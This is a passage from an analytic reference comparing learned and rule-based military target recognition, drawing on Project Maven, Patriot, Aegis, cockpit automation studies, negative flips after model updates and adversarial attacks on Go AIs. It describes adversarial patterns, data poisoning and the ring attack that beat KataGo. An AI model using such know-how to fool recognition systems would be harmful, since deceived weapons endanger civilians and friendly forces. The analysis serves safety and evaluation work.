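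The armed forces will also find it harder than car makers to fill gaps in their data. Developers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but the military will have much more trouble getting pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles, and those it has may come mostly from overhead. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images, but these depend on assumptions about what the real objects will look like.

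### Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

More public evidence exists about Project Maven than about any other learned recognition system used in war. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, and it has since grown into a targeting platform that every US combatant command uses. Much of what is known about its failures comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book about it in 2026. Her interviews about the book therefore do not independently confirm one another.

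Early accuracy figures for Project Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials. But Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

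Both could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 120 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 60 percent of its detections are wrong. For a weapon, the second figure is the share of targets that are wrongful. Neither source explains which measure it used.

Project Maven's first users were special operations troops in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The analysts found this distracting and stopped using the software. Some changed their minds later, after it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

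The most quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. A member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but by these figures it was, at least in the version the military had tested by then.

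The Military Times figures do not show that bad weather impaired Maven more than it impaired people, because they include no human figure for bad weather, and people see badly in fog too. Jensen and colleagues argue that a change in conditions can make a task harder for any system, however good, so robustness can only be judged against an alternative. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled with this comparison, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Defenders of the software also objected that comparing it with people was unfair, because it could search far more territory than they could and leave them to check what it found.

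Maven has performed worse in new places than it does on average. Once the software was good enough in the desert, the military tried it in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven could not recognise objects in snow. It had trouble with tanks and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made it useless for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

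The Americans gathered new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes officers demanding better algorithms overnight. The models' scores began to recover. By May, according to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently using Maven to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term it chose to avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

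Those totals show that the system had become useful, but they don't measure how many of the points were correct. The recovery also depended on conditions that might not exist in another war. The tanks sat in a long line under American satellites, and the United States was not under attack while its contractors worked. Manson thinks the delay would matter most in the opening days of a war, when the software's speed is supposed to be an advantage.

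Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that learned systems fail outside their training conditions "unpredictably and without warning". Maven's experience in Ukraine supports "unpredictably" better than "without warning". Nobody could have calculated in advance that scores would fall to 10 or 30 percent in the snow, but Maven had already failed against a new background in the Philippines, so its managers had good reason to expect trouble in the next unfamiliar place. The Patriot case was similar, in that tests had revealed misclassified tracks before anybody died.

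Some of Maven's problems began with the people who labelled its data. The project first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Labelling is still a problem, according to Manson, and one government contract for it is worth $700 million. Bad labels can undermine testing as well as training, because testers check a model's answers against labels that people wrote.

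### Ships and drones in 2025 and 2026

The newest public evidence concerns ships. In 2023 the US military began collecting many images of Chinese vessels, to avoid repeating in the Pacific what had happened in Ukraine. By the summer of 2025 the team could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that, Manson told Bateman, "sometimes" recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, despite all the data. On a small unmanned boat with a single camera, seawater splashing on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

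In the same interview with Bateman, Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she had investigated. She did not give an accuracy figure, and her explanation was mostly about organisation. Algorithms arrived late, they were hard to fit onto many different drones, and some manufacturers preferred their own. A demonstration on a screen and a failure to install the software on a drone are both weak evidence about how well the best current models would perform if installed.

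In the most alarming incident she described from the tests, an unmanned boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, capsized the boat towing it and turned towards the captain, who was by then in the water. The failure had nothing to do with recognition, and is closer to that of the Patriot launcher that fired when somebody made it ready than to any failure described in the literature on neural networks.

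Ukraine and Russia launch thousands of drones a day at each other. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported in June that Ukraine was already using AI to fly drones at targets, though pilots still flew most of them. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to an operator. This arrangement simplifies the software's task, because following a vehicle that a person has picked out is easier than identifying one. None of these reports gives a success rate for either task.

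American officers apparently expect to tolerate more mistakes at sea than in cities. The reasoning, as Manson heard it, is that a miss at sea hits water instead of civilians. In wartime, a commander might give civilian ships time to leave an area and then declare everything in it hostile, so the software would only need to detect that something is there.

Treating everything in a box of sea as hostile is a sensible way to reduce the harm from distribution shift, because it gives the model an easier task. But it is safe only as long as one's own ships stay out of the box. Manson also mentions the danger to friendly ships. The same assumption, that no friendly forces are present, failed over Iraq in 2003, when Patriot crews were defending against enemy missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

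### The school at Minab

During the first two weeks of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. The school was next to a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Because US forces were using Maven in the campaign, people quickly began citing the strike in arguments about AI.

Very little has been established about AI's role in the school strike. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a commentary, reports that others blamed the strike on AI using outdated information from before the school opened about ten years earlier. It adds that people were still involved in the decision and that nobody checked the old data against the latest satellite images. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no official public finding on whether AI had selected the school.

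Central Command said that AI was speeding up its work, and Manson has reported that Maven was part of this. But Maven combines many sources of data with several kinds of software. Its language models, for instance, helped speed up decisions and did not search images for targets. Knowing that a force used Maven therefore doesn't establish which part of it, if any, contributed to a given strike.

If the account in Noema is right, the error was in a record that nobody had updated, and an officer working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. In that case, the strike isn't evidence that a learned classifier failed in unfamiliar conditions. The commentary puts most of the blame on the Air Force's obsession with a high tempo of operations.

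### Altering an input on purpose

Adversarial inputs are possible partly because a model adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a barely visible change to each one shifts the model's total, z in the formula above, by 0.001. If all the shifts go in the same direction, they move z by 10, which is enough to raise a score from 0.007 to 0.993. A person might see no difference. Random dirt on a lens would hardly ever do this, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

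Deceiving a model by changing a digital file is much easier than doing so by changing a physical object. A pattern painted on a vehicle has to work from different distances and angles, in different light, and through a camera the attacker does not control. It may also stop working when the other side replaces its model. A laboratory success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a battlefield, unless the test varied these factors.

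Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on civilian examples. In the best known, adhesive tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. These examples show that the weakness exists, but not how often anyone could exploit it against a weapon. The group gives no success rates, and recognising a road sign from a car differs greatly from identifying an aircraft from an air-defence battery.

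The group also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training data so that the model misidentifies certain objects. This could be harder to discover than a painted pattern, because the model would behave normally on everything else. But the enemy would need access to the data, which a military can guard, though Maven's dependence on outside firms for labelling suggests that this may not be simple.

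Lohn thinks people give too much weight to vulnerability to attack when they call AI brittle. He observes that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, yet nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. The comparison works for most civilian software, where laws and ordinary decency deter sabotage, but works badly for weapons, because an enemy has every reason to sabotage them and the law of war doesn't forbid deceptions such as painting a truck.

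### What fixed rules had already met

Armed forces were deceiving automated systems long before anyone trained a neural network. Aircraft drop chaff, a reflective material that fills radar screens with false echoes. Decoys imitate a real target's shape, heat or movement, and spoofing sends false signals, such as a misleading reply to an IFF query. All three work because a machine responds to only a few measurable properties.

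An enemy who learns a written rule can exploit it every time, for example by staying just below a speed threshold, until someone changes the threshold. A learned model has no such written threshold to discover, and its weak points may be hard for both attackers and its owners to find.

Rule-based systems also failed in unfamiliar conditions. Oko probably encountered an alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that its designers had not allowed for. Patriot was designed to run for hours at a time against Soviet aircraft, but it ran for days against Scuds. These failures were essentially distribution shift, except that the assumptions came from engineers instead of a data set.

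One difference between Maven and older systems such as Oko and Patriot is how many conditions can matter. Oko and Patriot had to detect a few things against fairly plain backgrounds. Maven has to work with images of snow, jungle, damaged tanks and whatever else appears, and it is hard to list all of those conditions in advance, let alone test them.

Running the same model on many weapons adds less risk than people sometimes suggest, because copies of any software share the same faults. If 100 different operators each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a strange object, at least one will probably get it wrong, whereas 100 weapons running the same model may have a 1 percent chance of all getting it wrong together. Lohn similarly argues that differences between people provide safety. But Patriot batteries running the same software also had the same faults.

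The enemy's access to the system may be a bigger change. A Patriot battery is large, expensive and usually well guarded, while drones are meant to crash, and any drone that carries its own recognition model can deliver a copy of it to the enemy. According to Manson, an American experiment with weaponised jet skis in the Black Sea ended with one washing up in Turkey. An opponent with a copy of the model could test deceptions on it without using up a missile or revealing which ones worked.

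Deceiving a machine-learning system could cost more or less than deceiving a rule-based one. Chaff runs out and a convincing decoy has to be built, whereas a pattern known to fool a model only has to be painted on. But finding that pattern takes skilled people and a copy of the model or something close to it, and the pattern may not work on the model's next version.

The clearest difference is that defenders are less likely to notice an adversarial pattern than older kinds of interference. A crew facing heavy jamming or a cloud of chaff can usually tell that something is wrong, even if they can't see through it. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, is meant to make the software give an ordinary label with a high score. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people should stay involved because they can recognise attacks that fool the software. This is right for a camera, since a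 person who looks at a picture of a truck will still see a truck. People can help much less with radar signals, which nobody can check by eye, or when the crew sees only the label. Some errors in the older systems were also hard to notice, because Oko's false launches and Patriot's phantom missile looked genuine on the screen.

Deception also makes test results go out of date, because a measurement of how a model performs against an enemy's tricks holds only until the enemy thinks of a new one. Snow, as Lohn remarks, does not change the way it falls in order to confuse an algorithm. An army's measurement of how a model performs in snow should therefore still be roughly right the next winter.

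## Whether operators understood the older systems better than they could a learned classifier

A crew can catch a wrong target label only if somebody has a reason to doubt it. Engineers could read the rules inside Patriot and Aegis, but the soldiers and sailors at the consoles did not necessarily know what those rules would do. Complaints that learned software is opaque can give the impression that crews understood the older systems.

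### What a crew needs to know

Understanding a weapon's software can mean several things:

- knowing how it works inside, for example that Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second
- predicting what it will do with a given input or command, for example that a battery in automatic mode may fire as soon as somebody readies a launcher
- knowing when not to trust it, for example when other Patriot radars are working nearby

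Crews mainly need to predict what the software will do and know when to doubt it. The crew at Dhahran in 1991, for instance, needed to know when to restart the computer but did not need to know how it stored fractions. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* similarly argues that pilots can do without the engineering details but must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what it is meant to achieve.

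Knowing the software's rules is still indirectly useful. Someone who knows them can work out what the weapon will do in an untested situation and warn the crew.

### What Patriot crews knew

The Army psychologist John Hawley thinks operators can't tell when to step in unless they have a fairly deep knowledge of how a system's algorithms determine its actions. The Patriot crews of 2003 fell well short of this. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Instructors focused on certifying people for duty and judged success by whether trainees could carry out set procedures.

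Hawley calls operators trained this way brittle, in the same sense as the software, because they could handle the situations in the drills but not unusual ones. The people checking the software in 2003 therefore had much the same weakness that critics now expect of learned models, which can fail on situations their training data left out.

He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If so, the choice of mode matters less than it seems to, because a crew that confirms whatever appears on the screen adds little protection. Accounts of the Tornado shootdown disagree about the mode: Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says that Patriots were firing automatically at the time, while the British inquiry describes a crew that decided to fire.

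The order that led to Nathan White's death is the clearest case of someone failing to predict what a simple rule would do. Breaking Defense reports that neither Army leaders nor operators understood that Patriot's software, adapted from a system for stopping nuclear missiles, was still biased towards shooting. Hawley, on whom the article relies heavily, makes the milder claim that the Army did not fully grasp how much harder it was to identify objects in Patriot's airspace.

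Some specialists foresaw the problem. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automated air defence, and he reports that one of the Army's lead investigators later told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is Hawley's own account, and he claims only that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, not when or how often they will make them.

The Army has since accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, and it teaches trainees to question and check the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

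Even a well-trained crew has to stay alert, and would still have to if a learned classifier replaced the rules. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Aegis and a more sceptical Navy

Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things automatically, but the Navy and the Army taught their crews different attitudes to the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared them. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of conditions that the crew can switch on:

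| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies tracks | Separate doctrines for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false tracks | One automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats, but a person orders the shot | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic mode |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even with the automatic functions on. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might well be faulty.

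Crews needed that warning, but the manual gave them few ways to act on it in an emergency. It told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that had not given the right reply. If there was no time for that, they had to assume the contact was an enemy, even if they knew that IFF was unreliable.

The official investigation of the Vincennes disaster does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and people failed to trust it. Aegis recorded the airliner's climb correctly, but the IFF code it received was one that military aircraft also use, so the crew had no civilian identification to reject.

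The comparison shows that two organisations can give their crews very different expectations of similar rule-based software, so the readability of the rules cannot decide how far a crew trusts them. It doesn't show that either service's approach is safer, because it rests on a few disasters up to 15 years apart, in very different circumstances.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Airliners provide better evidence about what people know of written rules. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long flight in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen already flew aircraft with this kind of automated cockpit and averaged about 1,000 hours in them. The other six were finishing their training. During the flight, an instructor gave them tasks and asked what the automation would do next.

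One question concerned the autothrottle, which sets engine power. Early in the take-off run, it moves the throttle levers forward to take-off power, and moves them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots it stops moving them, and the pilot can then set them by hand. A pilot who wants to abandon the take-off at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step when they described what they would do.

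| What the researchers asked | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict every mode indication during take-off | 1 |
| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The software was working as designed, and its rules were fixed. Yet seven pilots could not name any way of leaving the approach mode, which they might have to do immediately to avoid another aircraft. When the instructor simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had disappeared.

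The same pilots did well at routine tasks such as changing the route, which gave fewer than six of them any trouble. Experience helped with some less common tasks, but the experienced pilots did clearly better on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods think pilots get by with a few familiar methods, so they seldom discover what they don't know. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Others could recite a fact about the system but could not apply it in flight.

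The sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and many of the results come from pilots' answers to questions rather than their actions. Some pilots said they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them. The study also did not include a learned system for comparison. But it is good evidence that fixed, documented rules are not enough to give trained professionals an accurate understanding of what a machine will do.

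A team of specialists also found that pilots often understood cockpit automation poorly, according to the journalist David Learmount's summary of their report. Most pilots told the team that they learned to handle it mainly on the job, and that becoming competent took about a year of airline flying.

In the 2009 crash of Air France 447, frozen speed sensors disconnected the autopilot and put the flight controls into an emergency mode. According to Breaking Defense, the software normally blocked dangerous commands, but in this mode it let the pilots do anything. The pilots had encountered the mode only in simulators. One of them kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

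### Predicting what a learned model will do

Experiments have tested whether people can predict a learned model's outputs and notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Some saw the model's inner workings, and others only its estimates. The model used either a few facts about each apartment or many.

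People were better at predicting a model's answers when it used only a few facts and they could see how it worked. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Measures that help people predict a model can therefore make them worse at knowing when to doubt it, and the reverse can also happen.

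In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people working on three tasks with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some people also saw explanations of the system's answers. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their joint results with the system.

Neither experiment resembles an air-defence battery, and the models were simpler than today's. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that measures that get people to verify a machine's output themselves work best against automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this review and add that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or take a lot of effort to follow, especially among people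 who know little about AI.

Operators need time to check for themselves, though. The Patriot crew that spared White's flight leader had time to examine the flight data, while the crews at the batteries that reported White did not. Neither a rule book nor an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read would have helped them.

### Automation bias among the public and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm"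 or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

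The rise is small, and the fall at the top is less certain because few participants had a strong background; only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since the advice was right about half the time and people were correct to follow it in those cases.

The experiment cannot show whether people trust rule-based and learned software differently, because it compared an algorithm with a person. It also used no real classifier. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so participants could not have learned which aircraft the algorithm tended to get wrong. The experiment tested how people respond to the words "AI algorithm", not whether they understand a weapon.

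In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of all rounds counted, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

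They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 percent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and only the five easier rounds. About four in nine rounds came with AI advice, so the total number of easier rounds with such advice should have been about:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

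Roughly half of those, or 262, should have contradicted the cadet's first answer. The paper reports 516, close to the full total, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the AI's advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because a cadet who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have disagreed with it at first.

Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' military education and exposure to AI for their results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. They had also scored 77 percent when practicing, while the public had scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

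Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in general, but here the description was no guide to accuracy, because the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also been told by their superiors that the system was reliable.

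### Whether crews need explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that armed forces expect too much from explainable AI, meaning methods for showing why a model gave an answer. He accepts that explanations help engineers design a system and find its faults, but thinks they help the people who use it in combat much less. Nobody is there to read them if a weapon operates without supervision. When someone is supervising, a short explanation may leave out what matters and a full one may take too long to read.

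Explanations can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heatmap highlights the parts of a photograph that a model used to identify a Siberian husky. A second heatmap of the same photograph, showing the evidence for classifying the animal as a transverse flute, looks almost the same.

Wood would rather have crews learn a system's habits by training with it, as a handler does with a military dog. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including a hopeful search for food and a more frantic one when Buddy knows food is there. If he wrote these differences down, a stranger who read the description would still see only a dog sniffing. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a good handler knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood fears that commanders may treat an explanation feature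 as a "check box" and neglect this kind of training.

The old accidents support much of Wood's argument. He points out that opacity did not cause the Vincennes disaster. It also did not cause the order to ready the Patriot launchers. But he underestimates the risk in air combat, where he thinks opaque software is unlikely to pick the wrong target. A fighter pilot probably shot down the three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. If so, the mistake was human, but it suggests that identification in air combat is harder than Wood assumes.

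The comparison with dogs also depends on conditions that armed forces often fail to provide. A handler works with one animal for a long time and quickly sees whether a guess about it was right. Patriot operators changed jobs too soon to become experts, and a crew on a quiet watch may never find out what an odd track was. A software update can also change a classifier's behavior much more suddenly than a dog's behavior normally changes.

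High accuracy makes such learning harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that sees the system make one mistake a year has little chance to learn what its mistakes look like. Exercises could show crews more mistakes, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks, and someone would have to collect a learned classifier's errors before a simulator could show them.

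### Writing the manual

One reply to Wood is that readable rules help crews indirectly, because engineers can use them to write accurate instructions. An engineer with Patriot's code could have written that in automatic mode, if the software already has a target, a launcher will fire as soon as somebody readies it. The engineer would not need trials to establish this, and it would hold however unusual the target was.

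Nobody could write such a sentence about how a large learned classifier labels aircraft. The best they could offer is a test result, for instance (with invented figures) that the software mislabelled three of 200 aircraft descending towards the battery with their transponders off. That could be very useful to a crew, but only in conditions like those in the test. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results can make up for the lack of an explanation. A system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer.

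The Tornado case is the strongest support for this reply. Someone who read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile could have warned crews that a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder might meet those criteria as it came in to land. That warning would have given the crew a reason to wait.

Even when a system follows written rules, someone has to explain them to the crew. When Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, it did not explain the change properly to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS followed written rules, all of which Boeing's engineers could read. Kahn and colleagues note that the pilots on those flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, did not react as Boeing had assumed they would.

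With a learned classifier, engineers could no longer work out such warnings from the code, but testing could still reveal some of them. Tests before the 2003 war had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and the Army could have warned its crews from those results alone. Crews using a hybrid weapon could also still have exact instructions for the parts that follow written rules, including the rules for when a launcher fires.

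## Whether a learned system can be corrected as a hand-coded one can

Warning a crew about a fault is a stopgap until somebody repairs the software. Hand-written rules seem clearly easier to change, because an engineer who finds the faulty line can rewrite it, and nobody can do that with a model that has millions of weights. But changing the line is only one part of a repair, and the other parts often went badly with the older weapons.

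### The two repairs step by step

Take the invented rule from the start of this reference, which misses missiles flying at 900 metres a second because its threshold is 1,000. Compare its repair with that of a learned classifier that misses the same missiles:

| Step | Hand-written rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Replay the recording and see which condition failed | Collect missed missiles and look for what they have in common |
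| Make the change | Lower the speed in the rule to 850 | Label the new recordings, add them to the training data and retrain |
| Test again | Check the cases that the new number affects | Check every kind of case |
| Field it | Install the new program | Install the new weights |

After the rule change, only objects flying at between 850 and 1,000 metres a second that also meet the rule's conditions on height and descent can get a different label, so testers know exactly which cases to check. Retraining a learned system to catch slow missiles can change the label of any object, because the same weights produce the labels for missiles, airliners and fighters.

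Rule changes can have side effects too, as the partial correction to Patriot's clock did in Skeel's account of Dhahran. An engineer could at least have searched the code for every place that used the clock, whereas a model's developers can't look up which cases depend on a given weight.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the updated version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90 to 93 percent, and 2 percent of all cases go from right to wrong. The gain of three points is what remains after those losses, so 5 percent of cases must have gone from wrong to right. For 1,000 cases:

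| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| **Old model wrong** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Twenty of the new model's 70 errors are negative flips, errors that users of the old model would not have seen. That number could not be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, which are compatible with anywhere from zero to 70 negative flips.

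The flips matter most if they fall on a rare but dangerous kind of case. If one test case in 1,000 is a friendly aircraft descending with its transponder off, a test of 10,000 cases contains about ten of them. An update could turn all ten from right to wrong and lower the overall score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) found that negative flips, cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, were common in image classifiers. The paper compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 percent of the test photographs correctly, but on 10.4 percent of the photographs only one of the two was right. Replacing one network with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2 percent of photographs with no gain in accuracy. Even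 an upgrade from AlexNet, an early network, to a far more accurate one caused negative flips on 3 percent.

This happens because many different sets of weights give about the same error rate while making different mistakes. Ordinary training rewards a model for being right on average and does not account for which cases the previous version got right.

Developers can reduce negative flips, the cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's output, more heavily on examples that the old model had classified correctly. In one test this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of cases, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut negative flips to 1.70 percent but needed about 16 times as many weights, which might not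 fit on a small drone. Neither method eliminated negative flips, and the only sure way to do so is to keep the old model with all its faults.

These networks date from the 2010s, and the percentages are a poor guide to a current military classifier. But the problem persists. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now count negative flips when they update language models or train them to suit people's preferences. An update can also undo protection against deception. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which the old model withstood tampering with a particular input but the new one does not. An armed force that retrained a classifier to recognise tanks in snow would need to retest whether painted patterns fool it.

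### When users know the old version's mistakes

An update can make a crew worse at its job even if the model improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises the program's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent, but the new errors are all among elderly patients, so the doctor keeps trusting predictions that have become unreliable.

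They tested the idea with a game in which online workers inspected objects with the help of an AI adviser called Marvin. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as getting every blue square wrong. Accepting a correct answer earned four cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also pay for a perfect answer, which cancelled out the reward. Accepting everything earned nothing on average:

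0.8 × 4 cents − 0.2 × 16 cents = 0

To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake. If it made new kinds, they earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn when it was wrong. Their results eventually levelled off.

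The game was simple and its players weren't soldiers, but it bears directly on Wood's proposal that crews should learn a system's habits as a dog handler learns a dog's. Every retraining may change those habits. A changed rule may also surprise a crew, but an engineer can usually describe the change in a sentence. For a retrained model, the best substitute is a list of test cases it now labels differently, which developers could give to crews with each update.

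Another figure in the same paper should be treated with caution. Bansal and colleagues used more data to retrain a model that predicts hospital deaths, and the new version reportedly stayed right on only 40 percent of the cases the first version had got right. By their formula, a model with that score could match its predecessor's accuracy only if the predecessor was right at most 62.5 percent of the time. They also write that the score would be zero if all the new model's errors were new, which doesn't follow from the formula. The experiment with Marvin is better evidence.

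### Retraining against a known trick

Correction is harder when an opponent is looking for weaknesses, because fixing one may leave many similar ones. The best-documented example comes from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than people. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo badly misjudges the danger. A program trained to do this won 97 percent of its games against one version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several of the strongest programs without a computer's help.

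In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker from winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the repaired program. They also tried two other defences, retraining an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds and building a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

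| Defence | Search by the defender (visits per move) | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples added, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| More examples added, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

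A visit is one step in the program's search for a move, and KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than people. All but one of the attackers in the table used some form of the ring attack. The other one tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The developer added examples of this trick and of the newer ring attack in February 2024, but the May version still lost most of its games to another form of the ring attack.

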